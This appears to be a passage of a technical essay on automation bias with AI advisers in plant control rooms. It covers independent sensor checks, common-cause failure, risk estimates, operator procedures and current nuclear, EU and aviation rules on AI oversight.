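*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024), a follow-up with 180 people, compared background information with a one-sentence explanation of the advice. The computer was again right 60% of the time. People made about 70% of decisions correctly with neither kind of help and about 80% with either or both. Those who had only the explanation changed their minds to match the computer slightly more often.

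The follow-up reused data from the earlier experiments for two of its four groups, so differences between the groups may partly reflect when the participants took part. The group with no help spent only about three seconds on each mission, hardly enough time to read six charts, so some of the gain may come simply from making people look for longer.

Telling people to check more carefully does not seem to work. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust in the adviser was inappropriate were prompted to take their time and check the display carefully, but their decisions were no more accurate. Students in Skitka's study also showed no measurable benefit from seeing the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

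For a slow problem, such as a drifting instrument in steady operation, a plant can reasonably ask operators for their own diagnosis before showing them the adviser's. In a fast transient, that delay may use up the time the adviser is supposed to save. As a compromise, the screen can show the key readings at the top and the advice below them at the same time. The adviser could also wait to show a diagnosis until it has been stable for a few seconds. The formaldehyde adviser corrected one wrong diagnosis after ten seconds, so a wait of slightly more than ten seconds would have hidden the mistake. No display should delay an alarm that calls for immediate protective action.

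Judging first can also go wrong when the operator's diagnosis is mistaken. An operator who has told the crew that a sensor is faulty may find it harder to accept correct advice that it is working.

### Checks outside the advisory system's data

Asking the operator to judge first won't help if the adviser and the operator use the same false value.

The most direct remedy is an instrument whose signal reaches the crew without passing through the advisory system or the network that feeds it. At the strainer reactor, this could be a thermometer on the jacket outlet with its own cable to a meter on the control room wall. The plant has to buy the instrument, run the cable and maintain both. The check fails if the plant neglects the instrument, as happened with the dirty sight glass at Texas City, or if someone later connects the meter to the plant network for convenience.

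Nuclear plants already have some of this separation. Lee and colleagues note that the control room's ordinary displays run on less protected equipment than the safety systems, and that data should flow only outward from the more secure systems. A reading on a safety panel is therefore a better check on an AI adviser than a reading in another window on the adviser's screen.

Physics provides another check. The heat carried away by the cooling jacket equals the flow of water multiplied by its heat capacity and its rise in temperature. Suppose the water normally enters at 25°C and leaves at 33°C, a rise of 8 degrees. If it now leaves at 41°C, the rise has doubled, so the flow must be about half of normal unless the reactor is giving off much more heat, and either explanation is a reason to cut the feed.

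Software can do such calculations continuously. Lee and colleagues' method for verifying the pressurizer level uses a Kalman filter, which predicts a quantity from a model of the plant and then corrects the prediction with the latest reading. For a single quantity, the correction is

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + K(y - \hat{x}), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the predicted level, $y$ is the reading, and $P$ and $R$ are the uncertainties of the prediction and the reading. Suppose the model predicts 6 metres, the display shows 5 metres, $P$ is 0.04 and $R$ is 0.01. Then $K$ is 0.8 and the new estimate is 5.2 metres, so a false reading would move the estimate most of the way towards the false value. The researchers' modification raises $R$ for any reading that keeps disagreeing with its prediction. If $R$ rises to 0.36, $K$ drops to 0.1 and the estimate stays at 5.9 metres.

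The software can be wrong when the plant changes in a way that its model does not include. If water leaks from the reactor, the level falls although the valve flows don't explain it. The software could then treat the true reading as false and report a level that looks safe. Lee and colleagues fitted their model to data from normal operation and tested it only on falsified readings, not on a real leak. They left the exact rule for raising $R$ to a later study, and they warn that an attacker who knows the plant thoroughly could design false values that match the model. An operator should therefore read the software's warning as "the level reading does not match the model", and check for a leak before dismissing the reading.

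Other software tries to identify the cause. *Support for Reactor Operators in Case of Cyber-Security Threats* (Smidts, Ray and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier built at Ohio State University and designed to tell cyber attacks from ordinary faults. Separate equipment, hidden from the plant's own network, collects physical readings, control signals and network traffic. Models of the equipment and duplicate controllers calculate what each component should be doing. The software compares this with what the component does and marks each result as normal, failed or compromised. A Bayesian network with 59 linked variables uses these results to estimate the probability that each component is healthy, broken or under attack.

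The researchers tested the classifier on a feedwater control system connected to a full nuclear plant simulator. They designed 19 attacks and seven faults, and tuned the network by hand on nine of the attacks and two of the faults. It classified all 15 remaining events correctly and found the right location in 14.

This result is promising, but the test was small. Only five of the 15 events were ordinary faults, so the true rate of recognising faults could be as low as about 48%. The same team designed the events and the classifier, and real attacks may not resemble the ones they designed. The independent data collection protects the software from most tampering, but a sensor damaged at the vessel would still give the monitoring equipment wrong readings.

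Even a much better classifier would often be wrong when it reported an attack. Suppose it detects every attack but misclassifies 5% of faults as attacks, and one abnormal event in 1,000 is an attack. Only about one in 51 of the events it labels as attacks would then be an actual attack. An attack report would therefore be a good reason to call the security team, but not to distrust every screen.

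The Ohio State team also designed a display that shows the verdict and recommends a response based on a game-theory model of the operator and an attacker. The tool is therefore also an advisory system, and its advice needs the same checks as any other.

Some checks can be misled by the same false data as the AI they check. In *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, Shin and Lee use a second model to judge how far to trust a neural network's diagnosis, based on which readings influenced it. This may catch a diagnosis that the network reached for unusual reasons. But the two models depend on the same readings, so a plausible false value could mislead both.

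### Rules for setting advice aside

Crews need to know in advance how to respond to a conflict, because a transient leaves no time to work it out. Lee and colleagues list several ways false data can mislead a crew that follows its procedures strictly. The crew may skip a manual step because its conditions seem unmet, stop a safety system because the conditions for stopping seem met, or enter the wrong procedure. The crew at Three Mile Island made the second mistake when it cut back the emergency cooling water because of a misleading water level.

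Operators should require more evidence before following advice that delays or weakens protection than before following advice that strengthens it. At the strainer reactor, for example, any operator should be able to cut the feed without permission, even if the AI recommends holding it. Holding the feed on the AI's advice should require the shift supervisor's agreement and a confirming reading from a source the AI doesn't use. For the same reason, nobody should stop a safety system based on a single reading or piece of advice.

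The rule reduces production because crews will sometimes cut the feed for a harmless sensor fault. Managers can easily undermine it by criticising an operator for an unnecessary cut, because the next operator will then wait. The rule can also lead crews to reject all advice out of habit, so the plant should keep counting how often they follow correct advice.

Crews should stop using a diagnosis when any of these things happens:

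- an independent reading contradicts it;
- the plant is outside the conditions in which the supplier tested the adviser;
- a reading that it depends on has failed or is under repair;
- the diagnosis keeps changing while the plant does not.

The crew should also stop using forecasts and estimates of remaining time that depend on the same diagnosis. As with the cockpit guidance on terrain warnings, it is better to disable the affected function than the whole system, and an engineer should clear any stored data before restoring the function. This works only if the supplier has documented which outputs depend on which readings. If nobody knows, the crew has to stop using the whole adviser.

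The operator who finds the conflict should tell the rest of the crew first, then the supervisor. The supervisor should call an instrument technician and the security contact with the same short message, for example "two temperature readings disagree and we have stopped using the diagnosis". Because both get the same message, the operator does not have to decide whether the cause is a fault or an attack, which the crews and controllers in earlier studies were poor at guessing. The supervisor should also tell the next shift and any other unit that uses the same adviser. Nobody passed the warning from Davis-Besse on to the operators at Three Mile Island. This procedure will lead to some unnecessary calls, and the security contact will stop responding promptly if there are too many.

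A crew can reach a safe state without a diagnosis when one action is acceptable whatever the cause. For example, cutting the feed at the strainer reactor prevents a runaway reaction if the cooling has failed, and loses the plant some production if the sensor has drifted.

For some equipment, no action is obviously safe. In the formaldehyde plant, both too little and too much nitrogen endanger the methanol tank, so a crew that doubts its flow reading cannot just add or remove gas. Stopping both the pump and the nitrogen supply should hold the pressure roughly steady if both valves close and nothing else is filling the tank. Engineers have to work out actions like this before an upset and write them into the procedure. If they can't find a safe action, the plant needs a better independent reading or a stronger safety system.

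### Drills with wrong advice

Crews can practise these rules in a simulator, but Bahner and colleagues' training experiment suggested that a drill about missed alarms is unlikely to help with wrong diagnoses. The drills should therefore include every kind of flawed advice listed earlier that the adviser could give.

Most of the advice in a drill should be right. At least one scenario should pair correct advice with a faulty independent gauge. Otherwise, crews would learn to always trust the gauge over the adviser, which is another form of automation bias. In another scenario, someone playing the supervisor should endorse wrong advice, to test whether a junior operator will still speak up. Regular sessions with the adviser switched off would preserve the crew's own diagnostic skill.

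After each run, the instructor can debrief and score the crew as in the tests described earlier, and should also record whether the crew took the safe action in time.

Simulator hours limit how much a plant can learn from drills with wrong advice. If six crews each meet two wrong recommendations in each of two sessions a year, the plant collects only 24 cases. It will therefore find particular weaknesses much sooner than it can show that training has improved the crews. Nobody seems to know how often crews need to repeat the drills, so a plant might start with every six months and adjust.

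### A conflict between the adviser and one independent reading

Suppose that the strainer reactor's temperature alarm sounds at 02:10. The reactor is at 86°C and the safety system will trip it at 95°C. The adviser blames the temperature sensor. The plant has installed the separate thermometer on the jacket outlet, and its wall meter has a mark at 33°C, the normal value. The adviser's screen could look like this, from top to bottom:

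| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Plant state | Reactor 86°C, rising 0.6°C a minute; cooling valve fully open; about 15 minutes to the trip |
| Deadline | Cut the feed by 02:15 unless the wall meter confirms the diagnosis |
| Test | If the sensor has drifted, the wall meter should read below 33°C. If cooling is failing, it should read above 33°C. |
| Advice | Sensor drift (90%): hold the feed. Loss of cooling (10%): cut the feed. |
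| Certainty needed | 95% to hold the feed |
| Data used | Reactor temperature and valve position, but not the wall meter |

The screen does not display the meter's value, so a fault or attack in the adviser's data cannot alter the meter's reading. The mark on the meter and a printed copy of the procedure protect the crew if someone alters the test itself.

The crew's procedure fits on a card:

1. Read the wall meter aloud before acting on the advice.
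2. If it reads below the mark and the supervisor agrees, hold the feed. Read the meter again every two minutes.
3. If it reads at or above the mark, or nobody can read it, or the crew has not agreed by the deadline, cut the feed. Do not wait for a diagnosis.
4. If the reactor temperature has not begun to fall three minutes later, trip the reactor by hand.
5. Stop using the diagnosis and every forecast based on it. Tell the supervisor, the instrument technician and the security contact that two readings disagree.
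6. Do not adjust the temperature sensor until a technician has compared it with another thermometer.

In this case, the wall meter reads 41°C, so the crew cuts the feed. Step 6 prevents the mistake described earlier, in which a technician recalibrates a healthy sensor.

A hypothetical example shows how useful one independent reading can be. The adviser blames the sensor 1,000 times and is right 900 times. The meter wrongly reads warm in 2% of sensor-drift cases and wrongly reads cool in 5% of lost-cooling cases. An unnecessary cut does one unit of harm, and wrongly holding the feed does 20.

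| Rule | Unnecessary cuts | Feed wrongly held | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the adviser | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Always cut the feed | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Follow the wall meter | 18 | 5 | 118 |

When the meter reads warm, the chance that the adviser is right drops from 90% to about 16%. When it reads cool, the chance rises to more than 99%, which is enough to justify holding the feed.

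The deadline protects a crew that cannot agree by having it act at 02:15, which leaves ten minutes for a task that typically takes three. Assuming the same spread of times as in the earlier calculation, the crew has about a 0.1% chance of running out of time, compared with 36% for a crew that follows the false lead.

The arrangement can still fail. If the thermometer has come loose from the pipe, it will read cool even if the reactor overheats, and the crew will hold the feed with more confidence than before. A technician has to test the thermometer regularly, because repeating the reading helps only if it still responds to the reactor's temperature. A crew may also ignore the deadline because the last few alarms were sensor faults. In either case the safety system has to stop the reactor, so it must not depend on the same temperature sensor as the adviser.

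## Judging whether the protection is good enough

The separate thermometer and the procedure card make the strainer reactor safer, but an assessor still has to decide whether the plant is safe enough to run with the advisory system. Process engineers usually start by multiplying how often trouble begins by the probability that each protection in turn fails.

Suppose a plant has two transients a year and the adviser is wrong in 5% of them. In 30% of those cases, the crew follows the wrong advice and does not recover in time. The safety system then has to stop the plant, and it fails once in 100 demands. With these invented figures, the number of harmful events a year is

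$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.0003$$

or about one in 3,300 years.

Whether that is good enough depends on what the company or its regulator will accept. If the limit is one such event in 10,000 years, the plant's rate is three times too high. A safety system that failed only once in 300 demands would meet the limit. Crews that followed wrong advice 10% of the time instead of 30% would also meet it, but training produced a smaller improvement than that in Skitka's experiment.

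The estimate counts only harm that begins with wrong advice, so it does not show whether the plant would be safer without the adviser. Suppose crews mishandle 4% of transients when they work alone and 1% when the advice is right. The plant would then have 0.0008 events a year without the adviser and about 0.0005 with it, so the adviser helps. If unaided crews mishandled only 2%, the plant would be slightly safer without it.

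### One sensor behind two protections

The safety system's failure rate of one in 100 describes equipment whose own parts break at random. Now suppose that the safety system reads the same temperature sensor as the adviser, and that the advice was wrong because this sensor is corrupted. If the sensor reads too low, the safety system has no reason to trip. If it fails half the time in these conditions, the estimate becomes

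$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.015$$

or one event in 67 years, which is fifty times as often. Nothing about the adviser or the crew has changed.

This is a common-cause failure, and better advice or training cannot make up for it. Even if the adviser were wrong half as often and crews followed it half as often, the result would still be more than 12 times the original estimate. Giving the safety system its own sensor removes the whole increase.

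The factor of fifty assumes that the shared sensor causes all the wrong advice. If the sensor causes only a share $s$, the safety system fails with probability $0.5s + 0.01(1-s)$. This probability is about twice as high at $s = 2\%$ as at $s = 0$. An assessor therefore can't dismiss a shared sensor just because it causes little of the wrong advice.

Duplicate sensors help less than the arithmetic suggests. Engineers often assume that a fraction $\beta$ of a component's failures will also hit its twin. If each sensor fails with probability $p$, both fail with probability

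$$P \approx \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2$$

With $p$ at 1% and $\beta$ at 10%, both sensors fail together about once in 900 times, compared with once in 10,000 if they were independent. A third identical sensor barely changes this, because the shared failures remain. A different kind of instrument, with its own cable and maintenance schedule, lowers $\beta$. The separate schedule matters because one technician with a faulty reference thermometer can miscalibrate every sensor in an afternoon.

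The same fault can also mislead the crew. If the corrupted sensor also feeds the display, the operators see a reading that supports the advice, and they might follow it 80% of the time instead of 30%. The estimated frequency then rises to 0.04 events per year, or one event in 25 years. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety systems, requires companies to consider such dependence between layers of protection, so an assessor can ask to see the analysis.

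Software adds a form of common-cause failure that plants have rarely had to consider. The same version of an adviser will tend to make the same mistake for every crew at every plant that has installed it, whereas two crews may interpret the same odd reading differently.

### How far to trust the number

If the plant has two transients a year and the AI's advice is wrong in 5% of them, operators would get wrong advice during a transient about once every ten years. That is too rare for the plant's operating history to confirm the estimate, so the inputs have to come from tests.

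Suppose the supplier tested the adviser on 20 simulated transients and it was wrong in one, and that two of the plant's six crews followed wrong advice in the simulator. These results fit the 5% and 30% above, but the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%, and the true share of crews from 4% to 78%. If both were at their lowest, there would be about one event in a million years, and if both were at their highest, about one in 260 years. Both extremes at once are unlikely, but this evidence isn't enough to tell whether the plant meets a limit of one event in 10,000 years.

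The factor of fifty is more dependable because the first three numbers cancel out, leaving only how much more often the safety system fails when it shares the bad sensor. The 50% failure rate is a guess, but even if the true figure were 10%, the shared sensor would raise the risk tenfold. The estimate is therefore better for comparing two designs of the same plant than for showing that either one is safe.

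The numbers also become outdated. If the supplier retrains the adviser, the results from the 20 test cases apply to software that the plant no longer uses. Crews' behavior changes too, because they have less reason to check an adviser that has been right for two years than they had on the day of the test.

Andreas Bye of Norway's Halden project writes in *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026) that an AI engineer may be pleased with correct answers 94% of the time, but nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an adviser's error causes an accident only if other protections also fail. Bye would confine an AI component to known inputs and outputs and rest the safety claim on conventional systems running in parallel. The estimate above shows that a 95% accurate adviser is tolerable if those systems are independent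 of it, but that even a 99% accurate one may not be if they share its data.

### Attacks and yearly frequencies

A yearly frequency works for pump failures because their causes change little from year to year. A deliberate attack depends on someone's intentions, which can change suddenly. An attacker can also wait for a transient, study the plant's defences and try again after a failed attempt. Ten years without an attack are therefore little evidence about whether one will happen in the eleventh.

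The assessor can instead assume the attack has happened and estimate the probability of harm. The table uses the same invented plant, with the attack timed to coincide with a transient.

| What the attacker can alter | Crew follows the advice | Safety system fails | Harm per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser's data only | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
| The sensor signal shared by adviser, display and safety system | 80% | 100% | 80% |

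A corrupted shared sensor defeats the safety system every time in the second row, compared with half the time before, because an attacker will choose the error that stops the system from tripping. A broken sensor may read too high or too low, and only one of these errors prevents a trip.

The assessor can make some decisions without probabilities. Youngblood and Le Blanc's rule is that at least two protected events should stand in the way of every route to damage, and it holds even if every unprotected signal is already corrupted. At the plant in the second row, one signal is enough to cause harm, so the plant fails this test however rare attacks are.

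Managers who don't know how likely an attack is can still weigh this protection against other spending by working out how likely an attack would have to be to justify it. Suppose a separate sensor for the safety system costs $10,000 a year and an accident would cost $50 million. The sensor cuts the chance that a successful attack causes an accident from 80% to 0.8%, because the crew is still deceived but the safety system works. It pays for itself if the plant expects more than about one successful attack in 4,000 years. Nobody can estimate the frequency of attacks well, but most people could agree on whether a plant should expect more or fewer than that.

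### Where the crew's error rate comes from

If a plant has no simulator results, the assessor can estimate the 30% using a human reliability analysis method. The NRC has developed two that deal with misleading information.

ATHEANA, short for A Technique for Human Event Analysis, dates from the 1990s. Its developers started from serious accidents, such as Three Mile Island, in which operators did something harmful for reasons that made sense to them. The analyst looks for an "error-forcing context", a combination of plant conditions and human factors that makes a particular mistake likely. The probability of the mistake is

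$$P(\text{error}) = \sum_i P(\text{context}_i) \times P(\text{error} \mid \text{context}_i)$$

For the strainer reactor, one context might be a confident wrong diagnosis, a display that agrees with it and a crew that has seen several harmless sensor faults that month. Suppose this context occurs in 5% of transients and leads crews to wrongly hold the feed 60% of the time, while in all other transients they do so 1% of the time. The overall error rate is then about 4%, rather than the 1% an analyst would estimate by considering only a typical crew, and three-quarters of it comes from the rare context.

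ATHEANA suits this problem well because it requires analysts to search for the situations in which advice is most likely to mislead. But its probabilities come largely from the judgement of experts, who have little experience of crews working with machine-learning advisers.

IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC method behind the time calculation earlier, is more structured. Besides the chance of running out of time, it estimates the chance that a crew fails at detecting information, understanding it, deciding, acting, or coordinating with other teams. For a task that needs several of these, the probabilities combine as

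$$P_c = 1 - \prod_j (1 - P_j)$$

The analyst sets each $P_j$ by rating conditions such as the familiarity of the scenario, the complexity of the task, and the completeness and reliability of the information, so the method can account for misleading information. If misleading information raises the chance of misunderstanding to 10%, while deciding fails 1% of the time and detecting and acting 0.1% each, then $P_c$ is about 11%, nearly all of it from misunderstanding. This would be a reason to spend money on an independent reading rather than on, say, larger alarm lights.

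Neither method appears to have a category for advice from machine learning. Bye argues that this need not matter, because most modern methods start from the human's role and so still work when AI replaces conventional automation. He also suggests that AI may not introduce new kinds of failure. He seems right about the structure, since an analyst can treat a wrong diagnosis as misleading information and a missing one as incomplete information.

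The methods' numerical estimates are less dependable. In the experiments described earlier, crews' willingness to follow a wrong diagnosis depended on how often the adviser had been right before and whether they had seen it fail, and people in other settings were swayed by the explanation that came with the advice. A rating for unreliable information does not capture these influences, because an adviser based on machine learning can be very reliable on most days and still mislead. Until someone collects data from crews working with such advisers, an assessor should use the methods to find the dangerous situations and the simulator to measure what crews do in them.

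### What the rules require in late 2026

After Three Mile Island, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission began requiring control room designs to reflect current human factors principles. Its staff review designs against a guide, NUREG-0711. According to *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), the guide calls for designers to justify what they automate, assess the burden of monitoring it, and show that operators can take over by hand when it fails. In the final validation, crews work through simulated events that should include failed sensors, automation and displays. A scenario in which a bad sensor produces bad advice would fit there. But the guide was written for conventional automation, and a designer could satisfy it with failures that are obvious to the crew.

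Since 2009, the US cyber security rule 10 CFR 73.54 has required nuclear plants to protect the digital systems behind their safety, security and emergency functions against attack. The rule covers the protection of equipment, so a plant can comply without testing whether a crew would notice falsified advice. Plants also have to decide whether the rule applies to an AI adviser, which is less obvious when the software only displays text.

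Both sets of requirements may change. A 2025 executive order directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, so an assessor should check the wording in force. The NRC is also still working out its approach to operators' use of AI. According to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, said in 2026 that the agency needs to understand what a licensee's AI does, what evidence it supports "and how it could fail". She also said the agency is evaluating where its regulatory approach may have to change.

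In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies from seven countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in any plant that controls physical equipment. Its firmest statement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

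The agencies recommend that plants test an AI system away from production, then on realistic equipment, and only then in service. Plants should also train staff to check its output against other sensors and their own senses, and set thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems. Suppliers should tell customers when they find signs that a product can give improper advice. The agencies also warn that staff who depend on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses.

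The agencies recommend ways to test the software and prepare the staff, but they never ask plants to give crews wrong advice and count how many follow it. A plant could adopt every recommendation and still not know how often its own crews would follow wrong advice, or how that rate compares with the 30%.

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists the main elements of this requirement. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

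The oversight duty has not started, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed it. The duty now starts on 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for systems in listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market when the duty starts is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same model. A plant could therefore install an adviser in 2030 that has never had to meet the duty, if the supplier sold the first copy before the start date.

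Many advisory systems may never be classed as high-risk. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it meets three conditions. It must be a safety component, it must serve digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and its user must be an officially designated critical entity. A nuclear power station could qualify. The strainer reactor would not, because making chemicals is not on the list. However, an adviser that forms part of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, might still be covered.

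The July amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and the preamble excludes systems meant solely for user assistance or performance optimisation. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that a system whose failure would endanger people still counts. A supplier could therefore argue that an adviser marketed as "operator assistance" is exempt, but an assessor could counter by showing how a crew that wrongly follows its advice would endanger people.

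The European Commission's draft guidelines tend to favour the supplier. One example is a system that warns a grid control centre of an impending outage so that the operator can switch loads. The Commission considers it not high-risk because it only adds to the operator's options and because a false warning does not cause an outage. That reasoning depends on the operator catching the mistake. An operator who switches loads because of a false warning may cause an outage, and one who has come to depend on the warnings may miss an outage when none arrives. These are the errors of commission and omission that the oversight duty is supposed to address.

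The draft is also hard to apply. McCann FitzGerald classes software as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions. But the Commission's examples describe a very similar system, whose findings an operator checks, as having no safety function. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 June 2026.

The duty may achieve little even where it applies. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the law requires suppliers to enable awareness of automation bias, although the bias occurs in the workplace and has causes that suppliers don't control. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that bias occurred usually requires knowing what the right decision was. A more basic objection is that awareness may not be enough, since many people in the simulator evidence followed an aid's mistakes despite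 being warned that it could be wrong.

Nothing in the duty expressly requires a test with wrong advice. Langer and colleagues describe two ways that regulators could check compliance. An auditor could work through a checklist, with items such as whether staff have been told that they tend to overtrust AI. This is cheap but may not show whether oversight works. Alternatively, researchers could have staff monitor the system and measure whether they detect its errors, which is informative but expensive. Langer and colleagues favour combining the two. The second option is much less of a burden for a control room with a simulator than for a bank or a hiring firm.

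**Aviation.** The AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly. The European Union's July amendment requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The short commentary *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as a technical correction that leaves the aviation authorities in charge. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been preparing its own approach. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts applications into three levels by how much they leave to the human, with advice on decisions in the lowest level. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. These deal mainly with how developers build, explain and validate the software, and do not appear to set a test in which pilots receive plausible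 wrong advice.

| Rule or guidance | Status | Test with wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|
| NRC control room review (NUREG-0711) | Review guidance | Partly: crews face failed sensors and automation |
| NRC cyber security rule (10 CFR 73.54) | Binding | No |
| CISA and partners | Voluntary | No |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | Not expressly |
| EASA's work on machine learning | Guidance and proposals | Apparently not |

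A plant may therefore meet every applicable rule and still have no evidence about the weakest number in its estimate, so the assessor will have to ask for that evidence.

### Evidence to ask for

Langer and colleagues criticize checklists because they can record that something exists without showing that it works, so the items below require results wherever possible.

| Ask for | Reason to worry |
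|---|---|
| A list of every reading the adviser uses and everything else that uses it | The list comes from drawings, and nobody has fed in a false value to see what changes. |
| Proof that the safety system has its own sensors, cables and calibration | One technician calibrates every sensor against the same reference. |
| Counts of right and wrong advice in transients, at each stated confidence level | The supplier offers one accuracy figure from normal operation. |
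| Simulator results with wrong advice: how many crews, how many followed it, how many recovered in time | The plant offers training certificates. |
| The same faults run without the adviser | Nobody knows how crews would do alone. |
| Test and repair records for the independent reading | The instrument works, but its last check was years ago. |
| Cases in which crews set the advice aside, and what happened next | There are none, or a manager criticised the operator. |
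| The software version that each test used | The supplier has updated the adviser since. |
| Names of everyone who can alter the adviser's data, model or documents, with the harm each could cause | One account can reach both the adviser and the safety system. |
| A recent shift run with the adviser switched off | Crews have not worked without it since installation. |

The items are not equally important. If the safety system is independent and can stop the plant by itself, crew errors mainly put production at risk, so even with poor evidence about the crew, the plant could reasonably use the adviser while it collects more evidence. If the safety system shares the adviser's data, even excellent simulator results should not reassure the assessor, because the crew is the only protection. The plant should separate the sensors first. Until it has, it could restrict the adviser to steady operation,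 where crews have time to check the advice.

Aircraft and some plants have no automatic system that can make every situation safe. In these cases, the crew's performance matters most, and an assessor should be reluctant to accept an AI adviser if nobody has tested how crews perform when its advice is wrong.

### Assessors who use AI

Assessors are starting to use AI too, for example to summarise a supplier's documents or search them for shared sensors. NRC staff have Microsoft's Copilot and an in-house tool. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, argues that reviewers can also have automation bias, though their risk differs from operators'. Reviewers have months to think, which protects them from some forms of this bias, but in that time they may learn that the tool is usually right and that checking it is tedious.

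Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear review is scarce, so he relies on evidence from other fields. In one hospital study he cites, accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3. Adding explanations to the biased advice made no significant difference. It is unknown whether safety reviewers would do as badly. They have more time and more colleagues checking their work, though the extra colleagues help only if each of them does the checking.

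His main remedy is for a qualified reviewer to form a view on any finding that matters to safety before seeing the AI's. An assessor could trace the safety system's sensors by hand, then compare the result with the tool's list. Every finding should also link to the document behind it and have a named person answerable for it. Reviewers should do some work without the tool to keep their skill. An AI tool that reports no shared sensors deserves particular suspicion, because it gives the reviewer no statement to check.

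Stein also recommends planting errors in the material and counting how many the reviewers catch, which gives a rough idea of how many real errors they have missed. Suppose a team finds six of ten planted errors and 12 real ones. If real errors are about as hard to find as planted ones, there were around 20 of them, and about eight are still in the safety case. With only ten planted errors this is a loose estimate, and the true number is likely to be higher because planted errors are probably easier to spot.

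An assessor's tool may also share a flaw with the system under review. If both run on the same language model, or were trained on the same supplier's documents, the tool may fail to flag the adviser's mistakes. This is a common-cause failure affecting both the plant and its inspection, so the assessor should find out which model each system uses before relying on the tool's agreement.
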